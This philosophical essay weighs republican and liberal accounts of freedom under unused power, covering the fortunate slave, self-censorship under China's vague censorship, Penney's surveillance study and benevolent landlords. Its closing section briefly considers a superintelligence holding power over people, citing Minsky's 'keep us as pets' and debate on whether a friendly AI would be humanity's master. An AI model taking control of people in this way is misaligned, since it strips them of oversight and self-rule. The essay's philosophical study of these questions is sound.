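One possibility is that we can't imagine the slave as described. What we know about slavery involves whippings, sales and separated families, and we may keep reacting to those even when told to leave them out. That would explain the difference, since we have no such associations with kindly giants. It also fits Carter and Shnayderman's remark that the example is wildly unrealistic. But it doesn't explain as well why people also object to one person *owning* another, which they can do while accepting that the owner is harmless.

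Carter and Kramer also explain such reactions by distinguishing being free to do something from doing it freely. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Republicanism and Political Theory*, Carter follows Serena Olsaretti in saying that a person does something unfreely if she does it because she has no acceptable alternative. A slave who works all day to avoid a beating works unfreely. This explains what is wrong in most real cases, but not in the case of the fortunate slave, who could refuse to work without consequence and so does not act unfreely either.

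Goldwater argues that republicans and liberals have both been wrong to accept the example of a slave with whom nobody interferes, because no such slave can exist. He starts with a prisoner, whose cell walls interfere with him the whole time he is inside, not only when he pushes against them. Otherwise, he could free himself by sitting still. Similarly, a person is unfree to do what an enforced law forbids, even if she never breaks it and the police never arrest her.

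Goldwater then asks what the lucky slave could do. He might want to publish an attack on slavery, get an education, hide his children from an auction or leave for a job elsewhere. If his master lets him stop being a slave, he is no longer an example of one, and if she doesn't, she interferes with him. The law may also forbid what she allows. Her permission doesn't make him free to do what the law forbids to slaves, just as a mafia boss's permission doesn't make anyone free to commit murder. Goldwater suspects that people overlook this because they picture a contented slave, who wants only what he can have, but liberals already agree that contentment doesn't make a slave free.

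This usefully corrects the usual account, which focuses on the master and leaves out the sheriff. Carter and Shnayderman's list must also include the condition that officials and strangers are unlikely to enforce the rest of the law of slavery against the slave, which they cover only with the words "all other things being equal".

But Goldwater does not show that the example is impossible. He accepts that an unenforced law need not make people unfree, just as a cell does not confine someone who can slip between the bars. So we can suppose that nobody enforces the other laws against this slave, and that his master would let him do anything he asked, including leave for good, though she keeps the legal right to call him back. He would still legally be a slave. Goldwater could say that her right is itself a standing interference, like the cell wall, which he points out is hard even when nobody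 is pushing on it. But the wall would stop the prisoner if he tried to leave, whereas the master has the power to stop the slave but is not disposed to use it.

Goldwater considers domination outside the law in a footnote about a wife with equal legal rights and an employee who may resign. He says that if they are unfree, whatever makes them dominated also counts as a continuing interference. If every unused power counted as interference, his view would keep the word but give the same answers as Pettit's. It would also imply that the giant interferes with the villagers even while she stays in the distant hills.

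Kolodny tries to explain the difference by the slave's social standing. As Pettit describes his view, people have a claim not to be placed below another person in a social hierarchy. Someone can be inferior in this way because another person has power over her, because others have more influence over third parties than she does, or because they receive more respect and courtesy for no good reason. Slavery and caste are the extreme cases. An inequality matters less, or not at all, if it is brief, easy to escape or confined to one part of life, or if the people are equals in some deeper way.

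Kolodny adds that power over a person makes that person inferior only if it shows up in how those involved think, feel or behave. The stronger party may exercise the power or welcome it, for example by accepting gifts meant to placate him. Or the weaker party may submit to it, perhaps by feeling grateful that it isn't used. None of this happens in the giant's village, because the giant avoids the villagers, takes no pleasure in her power over them, and gives them no reason to be grateful or afraid. The slave's master, by contrast, has chosen to keep him, and everyone around them knows who is the slave. So Kolodny can explain why the slave's case troubles us and the giant's doesn't, even though the risks are the same.

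In his 2026 paper, Pettit denies that inferiority explains what is wrong with being under a master. A master or despot by definition has power over others, and Pettit thinks that the people under them complain first about this power. They come to rank below the master because others know about that power. Pettit also quotes Jake Zuehl's remark that the wrongness of slavery and caste is "heavily overdetermined", meaning that more than one thing is enough to make them wrong. Republicans and Kolodny can therefore start from the same examples and reach different complaints that are both sound.

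Pettit's main objection uses Henrik Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*, in which Torvald has great legal power over his wife, Nora. On Kolodny's view, Pettit says, Nora would no longer be subordinate to Torvald if he were entirely well-meaning and regretted having this power, so Kolodny would have a weaker reason than republicans to change the law. Worse, a weaker party could supposedly end her own subordination by becoming defiant, and would have herself to blame if she didn't.

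This objection is weaker than it looks. Pettit reads Kolodny as holding that any one of exercise, endorsement or submission is enough for subordination, so Torvald cannot end it alone while Nora still feels indebted to him. Some of what makes her inferior also depends on neither of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a man who rejects patriarchy but whose word still counts for more in court than a woman's. Similarly, however defiant Nora became, a bank could still refuse to deal with her except through her husband.

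Pettit has a stronger case about power that nobody notices. He says that people who later discover that someone had power over their basic liberties will recognise that they were badly placed at the time. Kolodny can't easily say that a woman is badly placed if she never knows that her guardian legally owns her, he takes no satisfaction in it, and she feels neither fear nor gratitude. Yet she might well be appalled to find out, even if she also learned that he would never have stopped her from doing anything.

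However, she may still be appalled by her inferior standing. The law classed her as property whether or not she knew it. If we let a person's rank depend on laws and institutions as well as on attitudes, as Gädeke does, inferiority can explain this case too. The value claim is then false, because the probability of interference doesn't account for everything bad about the woman's position. But it doesn't follow that Pettit is right to call what it leaves out a loss of *freedom*. To show that power is bad apart from both risk and rank, he needs a case with neither, and the closest ones are the giant in the hills and Tania beside the lift. Sue may reasonably resent having to wait for Tania to move, whereas the villagers don't have to wait for anything.

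## Compliance, self-censorship and flattery under unused power

The giant and the fortunate slave's master leave their power unused because they do not want to use it. Outside such examples, power often goes unused because the people under it have already given its holder what he wants. Anticipatory compliance means changing one's behavior to suit a powerful party before that party makes any request or threat.

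### How compliance hides interference

Suppose Walter owns a local newspaper and most of the town's car parks, and can sack any of his journalists at will. Compliance might develop like this:

1. The journalists know that Walter can sack them, and they remember that a colleague who wrote about parking charges left soon afterwards.
2. Walter has never told them what he minds, so they guess.
3. They stop writing about car parks and, to be safe, about traffic and council contracts too.
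4. Walter reads nothing he dislikes, so he leaves everyone alone.
5. New journalists notice that nobody writes about car parks and do the same, often without knowing why.

In a newspaper owner's first year, his journalists submit 100 articles that criticise his businesses, and he blocks 80 of them. By the third year they submit only five, and he blocks four. The owner of a newspaper in the next town also blocks four critical articles that year, but his journalists submit 100.

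| Newspaper | Critical articles submitted | Blocked | Published | Share blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walter's, first year | 100 | 80 | 20 | 80% |
| Walter's, third year | 5 | 4 | 1 | 80% |
| Next town's | 100 | 4 | 96 | 4% |

The share of articles that Walter blocks has not changed. Because liberals look at this share, they avoid the mistake of counting blocked articles and concluding that he has become much more tolerant and that his journalists are now as free as those in the next town.

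But compliance also makes that share hard to estimate. Five articles are too few for a reliable estimate, and if the journalists submitted none, there would be no record to use. Those who still submit critical articles are also unlikely to be typical. If only Walter's favourite nephew dares to criticise him, Walter may publish every critical article he receives, and a researcher could easily conclude that he would publish criticism from anyone. A low rate of interference is therefore poor evidence that people are free by the liberal definition, though this problem doesn't refute the definition itself.

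### Skinner on servility

The historian Quentin Skinner (2002), in his lecture *A Third Concept of Liberty*, finds an account of compliance in the Roman historians Sallust and Tacitus and in the English parliamentarians who read them before the civil war. He argues that people who know they depend on an arbitrary ruler's goodwill censor themselves, even if the ruler never interferes and shows no sign of threatening to. They dare not show too much talent, for example, because absolute rulers, according to Sallust, are more suspicious of good men than of bad ones. They also feel they must agree with the ruler when he asks for advice.

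Tacitus describes Roman senators under the emperor Tiberius competing to propose the most servile motions. Tiberius could not bear public liberty, but their servility disgusted him too, and he used to call them "men ready to servitude" as he left the Senate. Skinner stresses that nobody was coercing or threatening the senators, and that they did what they felt the emperor expected.

However, Tacitus also remarks that the high priest Piso, who avoided flattery, died a natural death, and that this was rare at the time for a man of his rank. The senators therefore had good reason to think that displeasing Tiberius was dangerous, and he didn't need to threaten each of them. The story shows that power can work without specific threats, but it doesn't show that senators would flatter a ruler who posed no risk to them.

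Skinner argues that coercion and self-censorship work in the same way. A man who hands over his wallet at gunpoint has reviewed his options and chosen one he would not otherwise have chosen, as people do when they censor themselves. If coercion can limit his freedom, we can't deny that self-censorship limits theirs merely because they impose it on themselves.

Carter can accept this comparison, but he counts only a real readiness to interfere. He would therefore say that the senators were unfree to the extent that Tiberius would have punished them for keeping quiet, however frightened they were.

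Skinner gives modern examples in an interview with Filip Biały, *Freedom, Silent Power and the Role of an Historian*. Workers without a union take care not to offend an employer who can dismiss them at will, and women who depend on a partner's money may do the same at home. A poor country may give a foreign company low taxes and lax environmental rules before the company asks for them. In most of these cases the fear is probably well founded, because the employer might dismiss a troublesome worker and the company might invest elsewhere. The examples show how power can affect behaviour without an explicit threat, but they do not separate the effects of having power from the effects of the risk that it will be used.

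### The anaconda in the chandelier

In his essay *China: The Anaconda in the Chandelier* (2002), Perry Link, an American scholar of Chinese literature, argues that the Chinese Communist Party relies mainly on writers and editors to censor themselves, which leaves them guessing what is forbidden. The Soviet Union, by contrast, issued handbooks of forbidden phrases and employed a large bureaucracy to enforce them. Link compares the Party's authority to a giant snake coiled in a chandelier above people's heads. It hardly ever moves, and its silent message is "You yourself decide".

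Link thinks the Party keeps its prohibitions vague on purpose. In 2001, the Chinese authorities arrested two visiting sociologists, Gao Zhan, a legal resident of the United States, and Li Shaomin, an American citizen, and accused them of spying. They had collected "internal" documents, but so had many scholars whom the authorities had left alone. Other researchers could not tell what the two had done wrong, so more of them became afraid, and each had reason to avoid a wider range of activities. Vagueness also helps the police extract confessions. When Li asked why they had arrested him, they answered that he knew the reason himself. A rule that many people break also allows officials to arrest whomever they like and still claim to be enforcing the law.

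One young professor cancelled a research trip even though she studied the Tang dynasty, which ended in 907. She did not think her topic was dangerous, but she didn't know which topics were. Another scholar declined a television interview about the religious movement Falun Gong because he wanted to keep his access to China, though nobody had specifically threatened it. Link names neither scholar, and admits that he is complying too by withholding their names.

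A vague threat can silence a journalist on more topics than a specific one. Suppose Walter would sack a journalist for writing about one particular topic out of ten. Writing an article is worth 1 to her, and losing her job is worth −20. If he tells her which topic it is, she avoids it and writes about the other nine. If he doesn't, each topic carries a one-in-ten chance of dismissal, so the expected loss from writing about it is 0.1 × 20 = 2, which is more than the article is worth to her. She therefore avoids all ten topics, and Walter doesn't have to sack anyone.

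Carter's measure does not capture this difference. Under the clear rule, the chance that Walter would stop her from both writing about a topic and keeping her job is 1 for one topic and 0 for the other nine. Under the vague rule, it is 0.1 for each of the ten topics. The chances add up to 1 in both cases. If Walter has already made up his mind, she is actually free to write about nine of the topics and keep her job, but she does not know which nine. A liberal can still say that vagueness harms her, but must describe the harm as fear or ignorance and not as a further loss of freedom.

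Republicans can say more if the clear rule also binds Walter. He could then sack her only for writing about the one topic, so he would have less arbitrary power over her. But if he only announces what he dislikes today and may dislike something else tomorrow, his power is unchanged, and republicans also have to explain the extra silence by what she fears.

China is not a clear case of power without risk either. Link says the possibility of losing one's job, going to prison or being shot lies behind people's calculations. Friends had also told him roughly a dozen stories of the police inviting them for a "chat" when they visited China, and the police often warned visitors not to mention the threats. So one reason interference seems rare is that its victims keep quiet about it.

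### Wikipedia after the surveillance disclosures

Self-censorship is hard to study by asking people about it. Link notes that scholars do not like to admit to it and may not notice themselves doing it. In *Chilling Effects*, Jonathon Penney (2016) instead studied what people read. He asked whether people became less willing to read about terrorism on Wikipedia after June 2013, when newspapers began to publish documents leaked by Edward Snowden about the US National Security Agency's mass online surveillance.

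He chose 48 English-language articles that matched terrorism keywords the Department of Homeland Security used to monitor social media, such as "dirty bomb" and "suicide attack". These articles received about 81 million views from January 2012 to August 2014. He fitted one trend line to the months before the disclosures and another to the months after, and measured the gap between them in June 2013. This design, an interrupted time series, can distinguish a sudden drop from a decline already under way.

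Average monthly views fell from about 2.78 million before the disclosures to 2.25 million afterwards. The trend lines showed an immediate drop of more than 30 per cent, or just under 25 per cent without the article on Hamas, whose traffic soared during two conflicts in Gaza. Without that article, monthly views also went from growing by about 41,000 each month to shrinking by about 26,000.

Not all of this fall was due to the subject matter, because views of English Wikipedia as a whole fell by about 15 per cent in June 2013. Penney therefore compared the 30 terrorism articles that raised the most privacy concerns with articles on less sensitive subjects. Views fell by about 26 per cent for the terrorism articles, 19 per cent for articles on domestic security agencies, and 2 per cent for articles on infrastructure such as bridges. Only the fall for the terrorism articles was statistically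 significant. After he corrected for the fact that one month's traffic tends to resemble the next month's, the falls for the terrorism and security articles became 25 and 7 per cent. The corrected figures are much better evidence of an effect, because the uncorrected falls for these two groups are quite close.

The longer decline is less certain. The Signpost's *The chilling effect of surveillance on Wikipedia readers* (2017), a review in Wikipedia's community newspaper, points out that the study counted only desktop views, at a time when readers were moving to their phones. Some of the later drop may also reflect fading interest after the Boston Marathon bombing of April 2013, which probably drew extra readers to articles about terrorism. The comparison with articles about bridges can't rule this out, since the bombing gave people no reason to read those articles.

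Penney's study built on one by Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker, who found that Google searches for privacy-sensitive terms fell by about 5 per cent after the disclosures. But Penney also cites an experiment by Hermstrüwer and Dickert in which people did not behave more cautiously when others might see their embarrassing behaviour online.

Page views also cannot show why people stopped reading. Penney asked 415 internet users how likely they would be to avoid each of the 48 topics if they knew that the government was monitoring them, on a scale from 1 (very unlikely) to 5 (very likely). The average answer was 2.62, which was higher than their average answers about how likely they were to get into trouble, but below the midpoint of the scale. The respondents were not necessarily Wikipedia readers, and what they said they would do may differ from what they would actually do.

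Penney doubts that fear of prosecution can fully explain the fall, because there was little evidence that the authorities had punished anyone for reading Wikipedia. Following the legal scholar Daniel Solove, he suggests that people also worry that officials will label them deviant or that embarrassing information will come out. But these harms too can seem more or less likely, so his results fit the view that people respond to the believed probability of some harm, even if that harm is not prison.

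### Power, or the believed probability of its use

In a footnote to his 2002 lecture, Skinner comes close to the liberal position. He says that people who *know* that an absolute ruler will never interfere are under no constraint. Even the slightest probability of interference puts them under some pressure, which he suggests equals that probability multiplied by the expected harm. In another footnote he adds that dependence restricts people's liberty only when they are aware of it. On this version of his view, a slave who knew for certain that his master would never interfere would not be constrained. Skinner later moved closer to Pettit's position. In a 2008 passage that Laborde quotes, he writes that "the mere fact of living in subjection to arbitrary power" makes people unfree.

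His formula needs a correction before it can predict who will comply. In *The Long Shadow of Chinese Blacklists on American Academe*, Link (2013) reports that scholars whom China has blacklisted for a long time gradually lose their fear, and quotes a farmers' proverb, "Dead pigs aren't afraid of hot water." China has refused him visas since 1996. The probability that it will refuse him another is high and he still misses going, so Skinner's formula implies strong pressure. But Link has little reason to watch his words, because silence would probably not get him a visa. What matters is how much difference compliance makes:

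pressure to comply = (chance of interference if one does not comply − chance if one does) × harm

If the Chinese government is certain to refuse Link a visa whatever he writes, the pressure on him is (1 − 1) × harm = 0. A younger scholar who would face a 10 per cent chance of a ban if she spoke out, and none if she kept quiet, is under more pressure, even though Link is the one the government has banned. This is some evidence for the liberal explanation, because the government has as much power over Link's visa as ever, but his fear has faded along with the chance that obedience would help him.

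Republicans can reply that people under arbitrary power seldom know the probabilities. Asked by openDemocracy about surveillance, Skinner says the problem is that we do not know what may happen to us if we say certain things, rather than that we know something will. Carter and Shnayderman deny that a person's life would be precarious and fearful if interference were very unlikely. But she may have no way of finding out that it is unlikely. Walter does not have to explain his decisions, and he can break a promise to sack nobody. Laws and independent courts would give his journalists something to rely on besides their reading of his moods.

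The liberal can accept this important point about real powers. Arbitrary power makes people uncertain, their uncertainty makes interference seem more likely, and so they comply. Power then causes the harm through people's beliefs. But the liberal must widen the value claim, which explains what is bad about domination by the interference it makes *likely*. A journalist may give up a subject for twenty years because she wrongly but reasonably fears an owner who would never have sacked her. The interference she feared explains her loss, even though it was never likely.

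### Evidence that could separate the two

If compliance depends on how likely people think interference is, it should disappear once they are convinced that the risk is negligible, but some should remain if power has an effect of its own.

It seems to remain in one of Link's stories. A Princeton undergraduate who had won a summer internship with Human Rights Watch heard about the blacklist and asked Link whether she should still go. He told her going would not ruin her future, but she turned the internship down. But she may not have believed him, or she may have thought that even a 1 per cent chance of losing access to China was too much to risk for one summer. Without knowing what she believed, we can't tell whether she was responding to the power or to the risk.

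An experiment could come closer. Suppose volunteers write comments on a manager's plan for the manager to read. In one group, the manager can dock anyone's pay at will. In the other, only a computer can dock pay, and it picks people at random. Both groups see reliable records in which one person in 100 lost pay, whatever they had written, and each volunteer then estimates the risk. If the two groups give the same estimates and criticise the plan equally freely, the probability they believe they face explains their behaviour well enough. If those under the powerful manager are more flattering despite giving the same estimates, power has some further effect. Ordinary politeness could not explain the difference, because a manager reads the comments in both groups.

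Outside the laboratory, researchers would also have to rule out habit. Link told an audience in 2024 that self-censorship begins in fear and then becomes "naturalized" (Taipei Times, 2024). In his 2002 essay, he had observed that the phrase "Taiwan independence" had come to sound faintly improper even among Western specialists. Someone who has avoided a phrase for decades may keep avoiding it after the risk has gone, even if the power has gone too, so persistence alone does not favour the republican explanation. Newcomers would be a better test, provided they had never thought the risk serious and were not copying their colleagues.

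If people became servile under power that they were sure nobody would use, the value claim would be hard to defend, since neither likely nor feared interference could explain that harm. A liberal could still call such servility a mistake about one's situation rather than a loss of freedom. If people did not become servile, that would not refute Pettit, who thinks that people can be unfree without knowing it or changing their behavior. But he could no longer cite flattery and self-censorship to explain what is wrong with having a master whom everyone rightly trusts never to interfere.

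## Whether a reliably good will can secure freedom

Nobody has much reason to flatter a powerful person who will certainly never interfere. But a powerful person may hold back because of a passing mood, a settled character, or a nature that rules out wanting to interfere at all. These grades of benevolence protect others to very different degrees.

Lionel, Maud and Ned are landlords in Bertram's district, where the law lets them plough up their tenants' crops at will. All three let their tenants grow hemp. Lionel is in a good mood because his horse has won a race. Maud believes it is wrong to destroy other people's work, and she has acted on that belief for forty years, even when she was short of money or could not stand the tenant. Ned owns a plough and knows the law, but he is incapable of deciding to plough up a tenant's crop, and no insult, bribe or argument could bring him to do it.

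| What changes | Lionel lets the hemp stand | Maud lets the hemp stand | Ned lets the hemp stand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The landlord has a bad morning | No | Yes | Yes |
| The tenant insults the landlord | No | Yes | Yes |
| A neighbour offers £1,000 to have the crop destroyed | No | Yes | Yes |
| The landlord comes to think that tenants' work doesn't matter | No | No | This cannot happen |

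Whether a landlord's benevolence makes non-interference robust depends on which of these changes count. Lionel's good mood prevents interference under almost none of them. If his mood turns sour on one day in 20, the chance that it stays good through a 100-day growing season is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6 per cent. Maud's character prevents interference under every change except a change in the character itself. If she has a one in 1,000 chance of losing her conviction each year, she has a 96 per cent chance of keeping it for another forty years.

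Liberals would therefore count Maud's tenants as much freer than Lionel's. Lovett and Pettit accept that a person with a kindly master may be better off than one with a cruel master, but think both suffer domination "in the same sense".

### The argument against relying on goodwill

The republican case against goodwill runs as follows:

1. A person is free in a choice only if nobody would interfere, whatever the powerful party willed.
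2. Goodwill is a state of the powerful party's will.
3. So to find out whether the person is free, we have to suppose that the goodwill has gone.
4. If goodwill was the only thing holding the powerful party back, he might then interfere.
5. So goodwill alone cannot make a person free.

This argument does not depend on how firm the goodwill is, so republicans can give the same verdict on Lionel and Maud. Kolodny thinks that powerful people who are "resolutely disposed to refrain" from using their power do not make others their inferiors. Lovett and Pettit reply that such people still dominate others.

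The second step is less simple than it looks. Lovett and Pettit say that protection must hold however the powerful party would prefer the other person to choose. Suppose Maud comes to detest hemp and wants all her tenants to plant wheat. She still leaves the hemp alone, because she thinks the choice is theirs. Her character therefore protects them whatever she would like them to plant. To reach their conclusion, republicans have to suppose both that her preferences about crops change and that she loses the principle that stops her from acting on them.

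But they vary a landlord's dislike of doing wrong while holding the dislike of punishment fixed, since fines would otherwise deter nobody. Both are attitudes, and Maud's dislike of doing wrong may well be firmer than her dislike of punishment.

Republicans can answer that the fine is outside Maud's control. It works through her attitudes, but other people imposed it, and she cannot abolish it by changing her mind. This is a good answer if the people who keep the fine in place differ from Maud in some way that matters.

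### The wills behind the law

The law also depends on the goodwill of constables, judges and voters. Republicans therefore need to explain why they suppose that Maud has lost her goodwill but these people have kept theirs.

Pettit compares laws against domination to antibodies, which make a person immune to a disease just by being in the blood. He thinks these laws likewise protect people just by existing, whether or not anyone notices or appreciates them. But unlike antibodies, laws protect people only while others remain willing to uphold them. Kolodny objects that if the people who keep the state in check came to want to harm someone, they would only need to stop checking it and let it do the harm.

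Pettit replies that people who can keep a check in place together cannot necessarily remove it together. Drivers prevent collisions because each follows the rules of the road, expecting the others to do the same. That does not mean they could jointly stop, since they have no plan for stopping that each could expect the rest to join. He calls such a group a "plan-taking" team, one that can act together only in ways it already has plans for. Lifeguards with drills for a few kinds of emergency are another example.

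This does identify a difference between Maud and the citizens. She can end her tenants' protection with a single decision, while no citizen can end the law's protection alone, and the citizens have no ready means of ending it together. The first premise is therefore most defensible if narrowed to the claim that a person's protection against someone must not depend on that same person's goodwill, though it may depend on other people's.

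An individual citizen does not control the law either, so Pettit adds what he calls the tough-luck test. Suppose a council votes to build a road across a landowner's hemp field. If citizens share equally in a good enough system of control over the council, the landowner has reason to regard the decision as bad luck, because the system would have produced it even if nobody in authority had been hostile to her. When Bertram ploughs up a tenant's hemp, the tenant can't regard the loss as bad luck, since it happened only because Bertram wanted it to.

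However, a law can also lapse without anyone deciding to end it. Lovett and Pettit accept that popular control may fail in autocratic democracies, where the authorities intimidate people who might protest, and in apathetic ones, where too few people care. If the constables gradually stop bothering about hemp, the landowner loses her protection even though nobody chose to remove it. Pettit would treat this as a danger to weigh by its probability. A farmer choosing between Maud's conscience and a police force that was losing interest would surely weigh both dangers that way, and might sensibly prefer Maud's conscience.

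### What trust can protect against

*Freedom and Trust*, Simpson's rejoinder to Lovett and Pettit, makes a similar point about everyone's dependence on the wills of others. Even if Lovett and Pettit are right that such dependence is not always domination, any protection republicans can offer still needs goodwill from someone. They can only spread that need over many people.

Simpson (2023) gives a reason in *The Value of Trust* to think that goodwill can be the more robust protection. He compares trust with force, threats and deceit as ways of making other people reliable. Someone who complies because of a threat has no reason to keep complying once she can resist or escape. But if she accepts another person's trust and sees it as a reason to be trustworthy, that reason can survive many changes in her circumstances. Trust also saves the cost of "guard labour", the work of watching people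 and punishing those who don't comply.

Simpson is discussing trust in general, but his comparison also applies to the hemp.

| What changes | A fine would protect the tenant | Maud's character would protect the tenant |
|---|---|---|
| Maud loses her principles | Yes | No |
| The constable falls ill and nobody replaces him | No | Yes |
| Maud becomes so rich that the fine means nothing to her | No | Yes |

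The law and a good character each protect people in some circumstances where the other does not, so the law would not clearly be more robust if robustness only meant surviving many changes. Republicans prefer the law because it still protects people after the change they care about most, the loss of the powerful person's goodwill.

This defence of trust is weaker in the case of a slave. Simpson says that trust is unstable when betrayal is attractive and does the trusted person little harm, or when that person has a weak character. A slave owner whom no court will punish can betray his slave's trust with very little harm to himself. Simpson also describes trust as beginning when one person asks something of another and lets them decide whether to take it on. A slave depends on his master even if he doesn't trust him and the master has undertaken nothing. Finally, Simpson's main thesis is that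 trust should normally follow the evidence that someone is trustworthy. A tenant who wonders whether to trust Maud must therefore ask how likely she is to let him down, which is close to the question liberals ask.

Simpson also thinks that trusting people shows them respect, and that something is lost when we rely on threats instead. He cites the philosopher Annette Baier's remark that if shops need guards to stop people from poisoning the food, trust has already gone. But a law against poisoning food does not damage trust in the same way, since most shoppers never think about it. According to a summary by the Blavatnik School of Government, Simpson argues in one chapter that the rule of law and a culture of trust promote each other. If so, tenants seldom have to choose between a trustworthy landlord and a law that restrains her.

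### Why love can rest on goodwill

Pettit himself accepts that a good disposition can make some things robust. In *The Robust Demands of the Good* (2015), he argues that goods such as love and friendship require more than kind treatment in actual circumstances. A friend must be disposed to help even when it is inconvenient, such as when she is busy or the other person has lost all his money. This disposition makes her help robust, and it would be strange to call the friendship defective because she could stop caring. But Pettit ties respect, which requires people to robustly leave one another's choices alone, to laws and norms.

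One good reason for the difference is that no law could supply love. If a court fined a man whenever he neglected his wife, she might get reliable attention, but not his love. Love is partly a state of the lover's will, so we can't sensibly ask whether it would survive the loss of that state, the way we can ask whether a tenant's crop would survive the loss of his landlord's goodwill.

The contrast explains why laws can secure non-interference but not love. It does not show that a settled character cannot secure non-interference. To show that, Pettit has to add that freedom must survive the loss of the powerful person's goodwill, which repeats the first premise. The premise is plausible about a person's standing, since a wife with a loving husband and no legal rights clearly lacks something. But a liberal can agree that she lacks rights and still hold that, if her husband is as certain as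 Maud to leave her choices alone, she is no less free.

Respect in the everyday sense also seems to require a good disposition. A landlord who leaves his tenants' crops alone only because he fears the fine gives them security, but most people would say he does not respect them.

### A landlord who cannot will to interfere

Ned is a different problem for republicans, because the third step of their argument supposes that he has lost his goodwill, which is impossible. He could plough up the hemp if he wanted to, but he is incapable of wanting to. Whether he dominates his tenants depends on which of these facts determines what he has the power to do.

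The same distinction comes up in debates about free will. A man in a coma would perhaps get out of bed if he decided to, but he cannot decide to, so nobody would say that he is able to get up. By that reasoning, Ned is not able to plough up the hemp, so he has no power to interfere that he could leave unused.

Republicans' general claims about power support both answers. By the standard that Lovett and Pettit apply to capable teams, Ned is fully capable, since he lacks only the wish to interfere. But they also define domination as an uncontrolled ability to interfere *voluntarily*, and Pettit similarly says that whether people with power over others interfere "depends on their will". Ned can only will not to interfere, so he has no decision to make about whether to do so.

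Pettit's treatment of groups also favours the second answer. He denies that drivers have a collective power to attack cyclists, because they have no plan through which they could control for that result. If a group lacks a power because it cannot form a hostile will, it is hard to see why an individual who cannot form one should have that power. A republican might reply that the drivers have no joint will on the matter, whereas Ned has a will and his tenants live under it. But the republican complaint is that tenants act only by their landlord's permission, and Ned cannot give permission in any real sense, since he could never refuse it. Republicans should probably accept that he does not dominate anyone.

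That would do little damage to their position if nobody is like Ned, but more if ordinary moral revulsion counts as an inability. Many parents say they could not bring themselves to hurt their children, and Kramer's giant loathes the idea of interfering with the villagers. If these people lack the power to interfere, some benevolent masters may lack it too.

So republicans need to distinguish being unable to will something from being firmly unwilling to do it. They could ask whether any reason, temptation or experience would lead the person to choose differently. Maud would plough up the hemp if she came to believe that her tenants' work didn't matter, so she has the power to do it. This test does not involve probability in principle, but we can seldom know that nothing would change a person's mind, and our best evidence usually shows only that a change is very unlikely.

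A head injury might still alter Ned's nature, or he might sell his land to Lionel. Pettit would weigh these dangers by their probability, since nobody yet has power over Ned's tenants. So Pettit would say that Ned's tenants merely face a risk, even if the chance that an injury makes Ned hostile is one in 100. He would say that Maud's tenants are unfree now, even if the chance that she turns against them is only one in a million. These verdicts are consistent, but Ned's tenants would have far more reason to worry.

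The tenants may also be unable to tell the two landlords apart, since both have left every crop alone for as long as anyone remembers. A tenant who isn't sure which kind he has may be just as careful around Ned as around Maud.

### Parents and children

Parents are perhaps the most familiar real example of people who have great power over others and lasting goodwill towards them. Gheaus (2021) argues in *Child-rearing With Minimal Domination* that parents dominate their children despite this goodwill.

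The usual republican tests of arbitrary power do not suit small children, who cannot yet control how adults treat them. Gheaus therefore uses an older definition that Pettit once defended, under which power is dominating if it fails to track the interests of the person under it. Children have interests in their well-being, in becoming autonomous, and in making the choices they are already mature enough to make. A parent who could harm any of these interests with impunity dominates the child, even if the parent never does so.

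Much parental power serves the child. Somebody has to decide on meals and bedtimes, and a baby may not settle into a feeding rhythm if other adults can interfere whenever they like. But Gheaus points out that many legal systems also let parents refuse vaccinations that would benefit their children, and that parents can dismiss a nanny the child loves or cut off the child's friendships by moving house. She objects most strongly to the power to exclude other caring adults, because it gives parents a monopoly over the care their children receive.

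Gheaus does not want to abolish parents' dominating power completely. Parents share their lives with their children and make many decisions a day, so they cannot always consider only the child's interests. Children also need intimacy, which could not survive if officials constantly monitored their parents or the parents constantly monitored themselves. Suppose a father takes his daughter to a railway museum because he likes trains, although an afternoon in the park would have done her more good. A rule that prevented every such choice would also prevent much of what makes family life worth having. She concludes that children have an interest in growing up with people who have some dominating power over them, but not in having that power used.

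She therefore aims to minimise the domination. Parents would lose the right to shut other adults out of a child's life except for the child's own sake. She suggests compulsory early day care and a secular form of godparenting, so that every child has lasting relationships with several adults and can turn to one of them when care at home fails. She thinks republicans should accept some loss to children's other interests in return. Licensing only the best parents would also suit republican principles, but experts disagree about what good parenting is, and taking children from their existing parents could seriously harm the children.

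The political theorist John Ferejohn has proposed relying on parents' virtue instead. Gheaus replies that evidence of abuse and neglect shows how often virtue fails, and that republicans do not usually accept voluntary restraint as protection against power.

Gheaus's second reply does not fit easily with her definition. She says that those who advance a child's interests most "exercise power over the child in the least arbitrary way". If they advance those interests because of their good character, then good character makes their power less arbitrary, which republicans deny in the case of a benevolent master. Gheaus could answer that choosing good parents is a safeguard society imposes from outside. That is true of the choice, but once society has made it, the child still depends every day on the parents' goodwill.

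### Removing domination and justifying it

Gheaus thinks that some parental power is both dominating and justified. She considers such power regrettable even when justified, because it would be better if children could have good care and intimacy without it. So a defender of a benevolent master must show separately that the master's goodwill removes the domination and that it makes his power acceptable.

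A child's need for someone to take charge of her care justifies her parents' power over her. Goodwill helps to make a person fit for that task, but it does not justify the power by itself. Plenty of kind strangers would treat the child well, yet they have no right to decide where she lives. An adult slave has no such need for care, so even a kind master cannot justify his power in the same way.

Goodwill can affect whether a person is to blame for having power over someone else. In Ibsen's play, the law gives Torvald power over Nora, and he could not repeal it even if he wished to. Pettit holds that people can have a complaint about domination even when there is no offender to blame, and that they should then address it to the state, which can put things right. A well-meaning Torvald who regretted his power might therefore have done nothing wrong by having it, but Nora would still have good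 reason to demand a change in the law.

Maud cannot excuse herself in this way if she can give up her power. Suppose she could sign a lease that bound her and her heirs never to touch a tenant's crop. She would lose only a right she is sure she will never use. If she refused, her tenants could fairly ask why, and she could not answer, as a parent could, that they need someone with such power over them. Liberals would have reason to ask too, because her refusal would be some evidence that she might one day use that right.

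## Whether a near-certainly benevolent AI would dominate people

Maud's power over her tenants comes from a law, so she could give it up by signing a lease. A machine far more capable than any human, which writers on AI call a superintelligence, might have power over people whatever the law said. Many who fear such a machine want to make sure it cares about people, which they call the Friendly AI problem. In 1970, Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, described what might happen once computers took control: "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets."

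Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, uses Pettit's theory to argue that even a friendly superintelligence would be a disaster, because people would be its slaves. Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, replies that being dominated by one might not be so bad.

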